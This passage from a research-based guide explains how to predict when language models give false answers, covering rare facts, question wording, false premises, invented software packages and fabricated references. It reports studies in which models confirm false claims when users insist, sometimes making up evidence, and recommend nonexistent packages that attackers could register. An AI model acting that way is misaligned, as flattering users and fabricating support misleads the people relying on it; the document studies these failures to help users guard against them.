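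The most likely explanation is that the prompt let the model decide how much to write. It included a note that a less popular subject might yield only 5 or 10 facts, and an instruction to return an empty list if the model didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 could therefore leave out facts it was unsure of. In the test by Braslavski and colleagues, GPT-5 produced its usual 25 to 30 claims whether or not it knew that many facts.

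Other results in *Beyond Questions* support this. When Giordano and Razniewski asked for longer lists, GPT-5.4's precision fell from 78% to between 71% and 73%, and DeepSeek's fell from 69% to between 49% and 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 11 statements per subject at its lowest reasoning setting, with 85% precision. At its highest setting, it wrote 23, with 77% precision.

DeepSeek's result complicates this explanation, because in the popularity test its precision was 12 points lower for the least popular subjects than for the most popular, even though it was as free as GPT-5.4 to leave things out. That freedom evidently helps only if a model can identify the facts it is likely to get wrong. The two studies also differ in other ways that could matter. They used different models and measures of popularity, and Giordano and Razniewski excluded every subject whose Wikipedia article had fewer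 than 2,000 characters, which removes many of the rarest. Testing both kinds of prompt on the same model and subjects would settle the matter, but neither study did this.

For a user with a specific question, the results for GPT-5 are probably the better guide. "Who designed this house?" asks for one fact, so the model must answer or abstain and can't switch to a safer fact. When the request is open-ended, a long, detailed account of a little-known subject deserves more suspicion than a short one, although even short lists contain errors. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference text contradicted both claims. Goff taught in Norman for years, so here too the model may have given a familiar association instead of the rare fact.

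### Counting phrases in training text

Some large text collections are public, so researchers can count phrases in them directly instead of relying on proxies. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using RedPajama, a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), and two small models trained on it. For each question, they counted how often its sequences of one to five tokens occur in the collection.

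These question counts predicted errors poorly. Their AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is pure guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The probability that the model had assigned to its answer predicted errors better.

Combining the counts with the model's probabilities helped a little. On one set of questions, a classifier using only the probabilities correctly sorted at most 64% of answers into right and wrong, and adding the counts raised that to about 73%. Some of that gain came from catching obviously broken outputs, in which the model had written "Q:" and no answer. On the other two sets, the gain was less than two points.

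One reason for the weak result is that everyday language is full of new word combinations. In the same set of questions, 44% of the five-token sequences did not occur anywhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens, including the ordinary phrase "asked king to send him". If a question's wording is absent from the training text, the fact may still be there in other words.

Counting the exact name of a subject avoids this difficulty, because a name has few paraphrases. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) used the search tool Infini-gram to count names in Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents. They treated a term with at least 500 matches as common and one with 15 or fewer as rare, and they made up other terms that had no matches. Across eight models and several kinds of question, the rate at which models abstained on rare terms correlated strongly (0.78) with the rate for made-up terms,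 compared with only 0.31 for common terms.

These models respond to a rare term much as they do to one that doesn't exist. This result is about abstention and doesn't show how often the answers about rare terms were wrong, but it makes a name with only a handful of matches a reasonable warning sign. Dolma's data ends in 2023, so recent names will look rarer in it than they are.

### Rating a question step by step

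These findings suggest rating how common the subject is, then the attribute the question asks about, then the language, place and date, and using the lowest rating as the estimate for the fact. A document that states the fact has to mention both the subject and the attribute, so the fact can't be more common than the rarer of the two. Nobody has tested the whole procedure. It gives a rough ranking of questions by risk, which is enough for deciding where to be careful, but it doesn't give a percentage.

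The rarity of a fact's subject is the easiest part to estimate. Wikipedia publishes page views for every article, and a subject without an article can be presumed rare. Checking a second measure helps, because Braslavski and colleagues found that page views, incoming links, edits and the other measures they tried are not interchangeable. One option is the number of statements about the subject on Wikidata. In *Beyond Questions*, 62% of the subjects had fewer than 20 statements and only 5% had 50 or more. For a research paper, the citation count can be used in the same way.

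It is easy to classify well-known things as rare. The lowest tier of rivers includes the River Yare in England, and the lowest tier of cars includes the Renault Avantime, though many people have heard of both. The middle tier of disasters includes the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Shared names can make an obscure subject look well known. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, so a search for the name alone mostly measures the fame of the one in the United States.

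The attribute takes more judgement, since no website publishes its popularity. Kandpal and colleagues could count pairs of names because they already had the answers, which a user doesn't. A user can instead consider where the fact would appear. A fact in the first paragraph of an encyclopedia article also appears in most short accounts of the subject. One deep in a full-length biography appears in far fewer, and one known only from an archive may not be online at all. Searching for the subject together with words for the attribute (for example, "Dante" and "guild") is another way to estimate this.

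Language comes next because popularity differs between languages. Braslavski and colleagues found that English and Chinese page views had a correlation of about 0.6 for rivers and for cars, but only 0.16 for natural disasters, so a disaster that is famous in one language can be nearly unknown in the other. They also found support for 38% to 42% of GPT-5's claims in Chinese, compared with 55% to 67% in English. Part of that gap arises because Chinese Wikipedia has less coverage and the checker is less reliable in Chinese, so it isn't clear how much worse the answers were. It still seems sensible to lower the rating when most of the writing about a fact is in a language other than the one the user is writing in.

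Place is a weaker guide to rarity than one might expect. Wikipedia supported 62% of GPT-5's claims about rivers in the Americas and 45% of those about rivers in Europe, but for disasters the figures were 66% for the Americas and 74% for Europe. A continent is too coarse a category. Place should lower the rating when only local sources cover the fact, as with a town council's minutes. Date also matters, since old facts may survive only in archives and very recent ones may be missing from the training text.

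Dante makes a good test case because his fame is beyond doubt. Take three questions about him:

1. In which city was he born?
2. Which guild did he join?
3. How much money did he borrow in 1297, and from whom?

All three get the top rating for the subject, and someone who stopped there would trust the answers equally.

Dante's birthplace keeps its top rating throughout. Nearly every account of him, in every major language, mentions Florence, and many that don't state that he was born there still associate him with the city. A current model is therefore very unlikely to answer incorrectly.

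Dante's membership in the guild of physicians and apothecaries is a moderately rare fact, because Dante is famous but his guild is mentioned much less often than he is. Longer biographies and encyclopedia articles include it, but most writing about Dante concerns his poetry. A leading model has very probably stored the fact. A small model might not have, and might name a different Florentine guild. If anything important depends on the answer, it is worth the minute it takes to look up.

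The loan gets the lowest rating on almost every count. Records of Dante's borrowing survive, but the details are in specialist biographies and editions of documents, many of them in Italian. A model has been trained on a lot of text about Florence, its currency and its banking families, so it can produce a plausible sum and a plausible lender. Dante's fame may also make it less likely to abstain. Even a very good model's precise answer to this question is a guess until a source confirms it.

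### Errors that rarity does not predict

A model can still get a question wrong when the rarity rating is low, for example by repeating a popular misconception. Many books and websites have repeated that Einstein failed mathematics at school, yet a question about his schooling would score as fairly safe on every proxy. Braslavski and colleagues mention TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions that models have picked up in training, and FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change quickly.

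Page views can be misleading for recent facts. An earthquake last week may have one of the most viewed articles on Wikipedia, but a model trained before it happened can't have stored anything about it. Changes to old facts are harder to notice. If a company has just replaced its long-serving chief executive, the old one may appear thousands of times in the training text and the new one not at all. A user should compare the date of the fact with the model's training cutoff before looking at any proxy.

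Some rare facts have more than one recorded account. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about such facts. The best model gave all the recorded accounts for about 52% of the questions, and open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged about 5%. An answer can therefore match a good source and still mislead if it presents one account as the only one.

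Models also sometimes fail on questions that need no rare knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. For every group, at least three of four people had solved the original question. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When passing a group required four correct answers in a row on all four variants, the same models passed 86% of the groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%.

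About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so the risk is lower for someone who only types text. The nine best models passed between 83% and 97% of the groups without images. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that made this one different, or accepted a false premise. Common associations displace rare facts in a similar way, but here the question itself contained the correct information.

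How easy a question looks to a person doesn't reliably predict these failures. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, where the models did badly. A model that answers one question correctly may also fail on a similar one. When one of the 12 best models failed on any of the four variants in a group, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so models should make fewer errors on everyday questions of this kind than these figures suggest.

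## Warning signs in the wording and format of a request

The wording of a request can change the risk of a false answer, even though it doesn't change how rare the fact is. For example, the Great Sphinx of Giza stands west of the Nile. A model will probably correct a user who asks whether it stands east of the river, but if the user orders a report confirming that it does, the model may well write one that repeats the error. Users can spot signs like this before sending a request, although the evidence for some of them is thin.

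### Two meanings of "specific"

Advice on writing prompts often recommends being specific, but a question can be specific in two ways. The first is to make clear what it is about. "Tell me about Tesla" does not, since Tesla could be the carmaker, its shares or the inventor. The second is to require an exact detail. For example, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of an OpenAI test of factual memory, includes a question about the day, month and year in which the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. That question is unambiguous but hard to answer.

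A vague question is risky because the model has to choose a meaning. It may give a true answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the user may then take it as the answer to their own. The model may also mix up facts about two things that share a name.

A question that asks for an exact detail is risky because a rough idea of the answer isn't enough. Suppose a model has learned only that Racim was born in the 1890s. It could name the right decade, but if the user wants the exact day, 24 June 1896, it has about 3,650 dates to choose from. Some questions ask for an exact detail and also leave out necessary context. For example, "What was the exact turnover?" doesn't name the company or the year.

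### Vagueness and other features of a question

The largest study of vagueness is *What Makes a Good Query?* by Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) at the bank J.P. Morgan. They searched 369,837 English questions from 13 existing test sets for features associated with wrong answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labeled most of the features, such as whether a question was vague or contained rare words. Software that analyses grammar measured a few others.

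The researchers then estimated how risky each question was:

1. GPT-4o reworded the question, and the researchers kept six versions that software scored as close in meaning to the original.
2. GPT-4o answered each version.
3. A language model judged each answer. The researchers combined its verdict with two measures of how closely the wording matched the reference answer, but the verdict had 60% of the weight and the cut-off was 50%, so the verdict settled every case.
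4. A question was "safe" if none of the six answers counted as a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did.

Using six versions made it less likely that GPT-4o would do well just because it had memorised a test question.

The three classes have a natural order, so the researchers used an ordinal model, a statistical method for ordered categories. In its simplest version,

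log [P(class above k) / P(class k or below)] = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − τₖ.

Each x stands for a feature, and a yes-or-no feature is 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is the weight of that feature. The two thresholds τ separate safe from borderline and borderline from risky. The ratio on the left is the odds of a question being in a higher class. Adding a feature multiplies those odds by e^β, its odds ratio. The weight for lack of specificity is 0.868, so its odds ratio is e^0.868, or 2.38.

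An odds ratio of 2.38 multiplies the odds that a question is risky, not the probability. A question with a 20% chance of being risky has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of 0.595, which convert back to a probability of 0.595 / 1.595, or about 37%. The table shows the same calculation for other features.

| Feature of the question | Odds ratio | A 20% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
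| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 37% |
| Clause complexity | 1.76 | 31% |
| Negation | 1.36 | 25% |
| Rare words | 1.10 | 22% |
| Presupposition | 1.06 | 21% |
| Named entities | 1.01 (not significant) | 20% |
| Answerability | 0.33 | 8% |

These odds ratios don't account for which test set a question came from, and some sets were much harder than others. But when Watson and colleagues compared questions that were similar in source and in their other features, the vague ones were still about 20 percentage points more likely to be risky.

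The result for clause complexity (having several subordinate clauses) is harder to interpret. The same fairer comparison gave a difference of 8 to 10 points, but a software count of clauses had an odds ratio of 0.77, so more clauses went with less risk. The researchers suggest that extra structure sometimes gives the model useful context. Splitting up a tangled question is still sensible, but these results are weak evidence that it prevents hallucination.

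Answerability has the strongest link to hallucination of all the features, but it provides little information about wording. GPT-4o was told to label a question answerable if the answer could be verified from the supplied text or from widely known facts. Widely known facts are by definition not rare, so the label partly measures rarity. The label also applied to 93% of the questions, and the remaining 7% were too different for a fair comparison.

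The study has other limits. It tested only GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. GPT-4o also labeled the features, so a question may have counted as vague because the model had trouble with it. The results are correlations, because the researchers didn't test whether making vague questions clearer improved the answers. Some of the vague questions were also impossible to answer. One source, SQuAD, is a reading test, and the researchers also used its questions without the passages. A question such as "When did he leave the team?" (a made-up example) has no answer without the passage that says who he is.

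These findings are consistent with WikiProfile, where rewording made no significant difference. Every version of a question there clearly identified the same fact. Rewording seems to matter when it adds information the model would otherwise have to guess, such as a date, a place or which of two people with the same name the user means.

### Why rare words are not rare facts

Rare words barely raised the risk, although rare facts raise it strongly. A question with rare words often doesn't ask about a rare fact. One of the examples of rare wording that Watson and colleagues gave GPT-4o asks for the pathophysiology of rhabdomyolysis, the breakdown of damaged muscle. Few people use the word, but medical textbooks explain the condition, so a model has had many chances to learn about it.

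A question in ordinary words can be about a very rare fact. Haas and colleagues include one about how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college basketball team, in the 2017–18 season. Apart from the names, every word in the question is common, but few documents give the number (25).

Named entities had no significant effect for a similar reason. The label applies to a question containing any proper name, whether Einstein's or a private individual's. A user can therefore ignore how technical a question sounds and instead estimate how many documents are likely to state the answer.

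### Exact dates, figures and quotations

The evidence on exact details is less direct. While building their test, Haas and colleagues took a set of 1,073 questions and replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the test accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. With this change, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4%, even though only some of the questions had numerical answers. Some of its wrong numbers had evidently been close. Another question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and one model gave 180, which is close but too inaccurate to cite.

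Models also have trouble matching facts to dates. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models could distinguish the period when a past fact was true from periods when it wasn't. The best model did this without a mistake for only 6% of the facts, though this is a strict standard and the models are now old.

By contrast, when Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) raised the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, correct numerical answers held up better than other correct answers (*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*). But the researchers tested five models only on questions the models had already answered correctly, so the result doesn't show how often models get numbers wrong.

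An exact detail is probably risky mainly because it appears in fewer texts than the rough version. Many texts that mention a battle give the year, fewer give the day, and fewer still give the number of horses. If rarity is the main reason for the risk, a user who has already rated the rarity of the exact detail shouldn't count its precision as a second warning sign. Asking for no more precision than the task needs still helps. When a model gives an exact date, the year is more likely to be correct than the day.

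Quotations deserve the same caution because, unlike a paraphrase, a quotation must match the source word for word. In one test, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from Intel's manual to support a false assumption about how Intel processors write to memory.

### Requests that take something false for granted

The best evidence that wording itself matters comes from *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and presented each one to models in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report. A model passed only if it disagreed with a false claim or agreed with a true one. The table gives the pass rates for two models with reasoning switched on.

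| How the user puts the claim | False claims, GPT-5 Mini | False claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro | True claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether it is true | 79% | 84% | 80% |
| Has heard that it is true and wants to know more | 71% | 79% | 84% |
| Calls it accepted and asks for evidence | 67% | 76% | 86% |
| Asks for help with an article confirming it | 61% | 70% | 89% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 63% | 59% | 91% |

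As the wording became more insistent, Gemini agreed more often whether or not the claim was true, so it did worse on false claims and better on true ones. Reasoning reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Without reasoning, Gemini's pass rate on false claims fell to 45% for the most insistent wording.

Some of these failures come from doing as the user asked, since a report "confirming" something is one-sided by design. But Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two open models had supported a false claim, and found made-up evidence in about 12% of them, almost always when the user had asked for an article or a report.

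These results don't necessarily conflict with the odds ratio of 1.06 for presupposition in the study by Watson and colleagues. GPT-4o applied that label to 87% of the questions, because most questions take something for granted. "When did the chief executive admit the fraud?" assumes both a fraud and an admission, and is reasonable if both happened. A premise is a warning sign only when the user hasn't checked it.

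People often build false premises into questions without noticing. CREPE is a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them contain a false premise, according to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026). The models tested answered these questions as fluently as the others, so a reader could not tell from the style of an answer that the question had a false premise.

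Whether a model accepts a false premise may depend on whether the premise is useful for the task. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compares unsupported premises that help with a task to equally unsupported ones that don't, and finds that models adopted only the helpful ones. If this holds generally, the riskiest premise is one that supplies exactly what the model needs to answer.

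Models also differ greatly in how often they accept false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model designed to run on the user's device made up answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions. Comparable small models from the Gemma and Llama families did so for about 26% and 13%. The on-device model also rarely declined questions it should have answered, wrongly declining fewer than 1% of 150 ordinary questions.

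### Names of things that do not exist

A common false premise is that a named thing exists. PhantomBench, a test by Jung and Gonen, contains 62,411 plausible names for things that don't exist. They made the names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they merged "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only names with no matches in the Dolma collection. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample might exist, but leaving those out didn't change the findings.

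A response counted as a hallucination if it treated the thing as real. The table gives the rates for invented terms.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "When did it originate?" | "Where was it discovered?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

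Gemini 3.6 Flash treated an invented term as real about seven times as often when asked what it meant as when asked whether it existed. The model could often detect a problem, but a question that assumed the term was real made it much less likely to report one.

Models invented fewer answers to questions about dates than to questions about meaning, which is further evidence that asking for an exact detail isn't always riskier. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning allows a wider range of plausible answers. A model can build a definition of "entermolecule chemistry" from the parts of the name, but the name gives no clue to a date. The pattern is less consistent for invented events and works, where Gemini 2.5 Flash made up dates more often than descriptions.

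These results support asking a model whether something exists before asking about it. This precaution works less well for subtler false premises. In the CREPE test, asking the five models whether a question was sound hardly separated good questions from bad ones, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. Models seem to recognise an unknown name more easily than a false assumption about familiar things.

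Even a model that says it doesn't recognise a name can go on to state something false. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false or invented information in 11 of them. For example, given the made-up event "Delta Air train crash", one model correctly said it wasn't widely known, then described another made-up accident. Models also sometimes answer about a real thing with a similar name without mentioning the switch, which is easy to miss.

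### Invented software packages

In programming, a made-up name can be a security problem. Programmers rely on packages, which are ready-made code that they download from public registries. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name, and anyone who then follows the model's instructions installs the attacker's code.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named a package or feature that didn't exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. The models produced baseless code for 54% of these requests and refused 31%. In 1,547 responses to 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, they wrongly refused only once.

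One request mentioned a deadline and asked how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a made-up package for npm, the main JavaScript registry. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Another model attributed a different made-up package to Microsoft, which would discourage a reader from checking it.

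Dasu and colleagues pooled results from all 17 models and found that made-up npm packages led to baseless code 94% of the time, compared with 14% for misspelt names of real packages. The model can correct a misspelt name because it closely resembles a real one, whereas a well-formed invented name has no visible flaw. Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities, but even those with at least 80 billion parameters accepted made-up npm and Rust packages as real 85% of the time.

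The researchers also found that the outcome depended more on the request than on the model. Differences among the 270 requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while differences among the 17 models explained 15%. The remaining half includes cases where a particular model did unusually well or badly on a particular request. Thirty-three requests fooled at least 16 models, and 10 fooled none.

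This directly supports judging risk from the question, but the 34% depends on the mix of requests. The researchers deliberately included both obvious and well-hidden traps, and a more uniform set would have given a lower figure. They also tested no closed models, such as Claude or GPT-6.

Models also hallucinated more often when the request presented the task as a routine job of writing internal documentation (64% of requests) than when the user said they were learning the language (43%). The true gap could be anywhere from 8 to 34 percentage points. Each request appeared in only one of these forms, so differences between the tasks could explain some of the gap.

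A programmer can look up a recommended package in its registry to confirm that it exists, but also needs to check what it does and who published it before installing it. One model recommended "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope. A package with that name exists, but it does something unrelated.

### Formats that leave no room for doubt

The format a request demands can also discourage a model from leaving gaps in its answer. For example, a user might ask it to fill in a spreadsheet with the founder, founding date and number of employees of 50 companies. Some of these facts are much rarer than others, but the finished table makes all 150 answers look equally certain. If the user hasn't said what to do with missing information, an invented founding date may look like a better response than an empty cell.

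The remedy is to allow "unknown" as an entry. This is not guaranteed to work, since a DeepSeek model made up three birthdays for Adam Kalai after being told to answer only if it knew. None of the studies described here compared the same form with and without that option, so how much it helps is uncertain.

In the study by Watson and colleagues, 23% of multiple-choice questions were risky, compared with 45% of open questions and 8% of questions that came with a passage containing the relevant information. A forced choice still isn't safe. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and seeing the right answer can help a model recall it, but a user who makes up the options may leave out the right one.

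Asking for a fixed number of items can create a false premise. "Name the five women who signed the treaty" assumes there were five. If there were only three, or the model can recall only three, it may invent two more names to reach five. Giordano and Razniewski found that models were less accurate when asked for longer lists, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test requests for an exact number. Asking for "up to five" avoids the problem.

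The effect of asking for a short answer is less clear. A short answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong, but it may leave no room for a caveat. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, the typical refusal was about 2,950 characters long and the typical confident fabrication about 2,240, so expressing doubt did take more space. But requests for something short were among both the most and the least risky ways of presenting a task. A user who wants a brief answer can also ask for one sentence on anything doubtful.

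### A checklist for wording and format

This checklist is meant to be used with the rarity rating, because a clear, neutral question about a very rare fact is still risky. Nobody has measured how the signs combine, so adding them up won't give a meaningful score.

| Warning sign | Support | What to do before sending the request |
|---|---|---|
| It asks for text that confirms a claim | Well supported | Ask neutrally whether the claim is true |
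| It assumes something the user hasn't checked | Well supported | Check the assumption first, preferably outside the model |
| It names a term, event or package that may not exist | Well supported | Ask whether it exists, then look it up |
| It leaves out which person, place, period or task is meant | Well supported as a correlation, but for one 2024 model | Add the missing detail |
| It contains several nested clauses | Weakly supported | Split it into separate questions |
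| It demands an exact date, figure or quotation | Weakly supported as a risk separate from rarity | Ask only for the precision the task needs |
| It presents a doubtful task as routine work | Weakly supported, and only for code | Ask whether the task is possible |
| It demands a fixed number of items | Weakly supported | Write "up to five" instead of "five" |
| It has no place for "I don't know" | Weakly supported | Allow "unknown" as an answer |
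| It demands a very short answer | Weakly supported, with mixed results | Leave room for a caveat |
| It contains rare words or proper names | Little or no effect in one 2024 model | Rate the rarity of the fact instead |

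## Requests for references and court cases

A request like "give me five papers on this, with journal, volume and page numbers" has several of these warning signs. The answer needs exact details and a fixed number of items, and there is no obvious place for "I don't know". Models often respond with papers that don't exist, but references are among the easiest kinds of answer to check.

References are hard for a model because many details have to be right. A full reference to an article gives its authors, title, journal, year, volume, issue and pages. It usually also gives a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that the publisher registers and that works as a web link. People who discuss an article normally mention the authors and the year, but page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists and catalogues. A model may therefore have learned part of a reference well and the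 rest hardly at all. But the format is the same in millions of examples, so a model can reproduce it perfectly without knowing any paper on the subject.

References are easy to check because public registers record them. Anyone can look up a DOI, an article's title or a published court decision in a minute or two. Most rare facts, such as the details of Dante's loans, have no such register.

### How a model assembles an invented reference

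*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, which sorts customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. It named an article that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. It placed the article in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* for 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10.

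Several of its parts are real, however. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan have published marketing research together, although GPT-4.1 gave them the initials P. and B. The journal exists, and the title starts with the same words as a 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", which appeared in a different journal. Niimi suggests that the model merged several genuine entries into one.

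A quick check can therefore fail, because a search for the two authors, the journal or the first few words of the title would find something real. The reader has to search for the whole title and see whether these authors published it in this journal.

### What predicts an invented reference

Rarity doesn't fully explain invented references, but it helps predict them. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a proxy for its popularity and had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 19 were to papers that didn't exist. The study's average scores imply that only about 17 of the other 81 were correct in every detail.

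For those 81, Niimi measured how closely the model's record resembled the real one, on a scale where 1 means practically the same text. Similarity correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the records almost word for word.

The correlation leaves out the 19 invented papers, so it measures how well the model remembered real papers, not how often it invented papers. Niimi also found that, across all 100 records, those with more citations scored better. But an invented paper has no citations and presumably counted as a low-citation record, which would make that result partly circular. The sample is small and covers one model and one discipline. The prompt also required five papers in a fixed data format with no explanation. Niimi notes that this effectively ruled out "I don't know", although the model could leave individual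 fields blank.

A user can judge how much research there is on a topic, even when they can't look up a paper's citation count because the paper may not exist. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether GPT-4o's rate of invented references varies with how well studied a topic is, using three mental disorders. For each disorder, they had GPT-4o write a general literature review and a specialised one on digital treatments, each with at least 20 references. The table gives the share of references that GPT-4o invented.

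| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 3% (1 of 35) | 9% (3 of 33) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 17% (6 of 36) | 46% (11 of 24) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 32% (10 of 31) | 24% (4 of 17) | 29% |

The difference between depression and the two less familiar disorders is too large to be due to chance. The effect of a specialised request is much less certain, because it was statistically significant only for binge eating disorder, and for body dysmorphic disorder the specialised review had the lower rate. Each of the six reviews was also a single response, so another run could have given quite different figures.

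Of the 141 references that existed, 64 had at least one wrong detail, so only 77 of all 176 (44%) were both real and fully correct.

References are also less reliable when the request is for recent papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten small and mid-sized models for papers on about 100 topics in four disciplines, without web search, and used software to look for matches in three scholarly databases. When the request was for recent advances, 74% of the references had no good match, compared with 55% when it was for the most important papers. All ten models did worse on recent work. The share without a good match was also lower in language processing and AI (27%) than in structural engineering (50%), where more of the research is behind paywalls.

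These percentages overstate how often the models invented papers, because a real paper with a garbled title could also fail to match. By Naser's strict standard, the models' overall rates ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A looser standard, which accepted probable matches, lowered the range to 9% to 24%. Another model searched the web for 75 of the probable matches and found that 71 were real.

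Naser also concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, since none appeared in 3,030 responses to requests that didn't ask for any. But those prompts told the models not to cite papers, so the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for dates among about 330,000 references generated by 13 models released in late 2024 and 2025. No sufficiently similar title could be found for 28% of the references dated 2000 and 99% of those dated 2025. Most of the models finished training too early to have learned much about papers from 2025.

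The models' overall rates ran from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, and GPT-5's was 51%. The smaller GPT-5-mini did much better in Naser's test. This may be because Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and GPT-5-mini gave far fewer references than most. Some of Naser's prompts also supplied a list of real papers to choose from. Xu and colleagues required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, although the number made no consistent difference.

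A rate from one study is therefore a poor forecast for another model or prompt, and old results are even less useful. In Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. The more dependable finding is that models are more likely to invent references when asked about little-studied topics or recent papers. A user who needs recent work can ask the model for the best-known older paper, confirm that it exists, and then use a scholarly search engine to find newer papers that cite it.

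### Which details fail most often

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and author of each of 931 papers known to exist. They asked for the full reference in BibTeX, a common format for bibliographic data. The models made errors even though they could search the web. The table shows how often each field was correct. Popular papers are highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, and recent papers are from 2025 and 2026.

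| Field | All papers | Popular papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 91% | 97% | 80% |
| Year | 88% | 99% | 67% |
| Journal or conference | 88% | 97% | 67% |
| Volume | 83% | 90% | 57% |
| Title | 81% | 91% | 72% |
| Pages | 78% | 93% | 41% |
| DOI | 76% | 90% | 52% |
| Issue number | 72% | 74% | 59% |

The figure for authors overstates the models' accuracy because only the first author's surname had to be correct. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname, accuracy fell to about 80%. The figure for titles understates accuracy, since the models had received the title in the request and most of the errors were small differences in its form.

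The model failed most often on the issue number, usually by leaving it out. The number was missing from 25% of the references that should have had one and wrong in only about 3%. A missing issue number is much less harmful than an invented page number, which readers can mistake for a real one.

Overall, 84% of the fields were correct, but only 51% of the references were entirely correct. If errors were scattered at random, fewer than a quarter of the references would have had none. Errors tend to occur together, partly because a model sometimes supplies details from a different paper. For example, when the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was wrong or missing 98% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that checking the author, year and journal is enough to detect when a model has swapped in a different paper. Complete swaps were rare, however, and about two-thirds of the faulty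 references had only one or two errors.

### Invented references in published research

Many invented references are published. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles. They searched scholarly databases for each title and counted the titles with no match.

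Some titles had always failed to match, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The share of unmatched titles was stable until late 2022 and then began to rise, so the researchers treated the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections, and 1.9% in SSRN, a server used mainly for social science and law.

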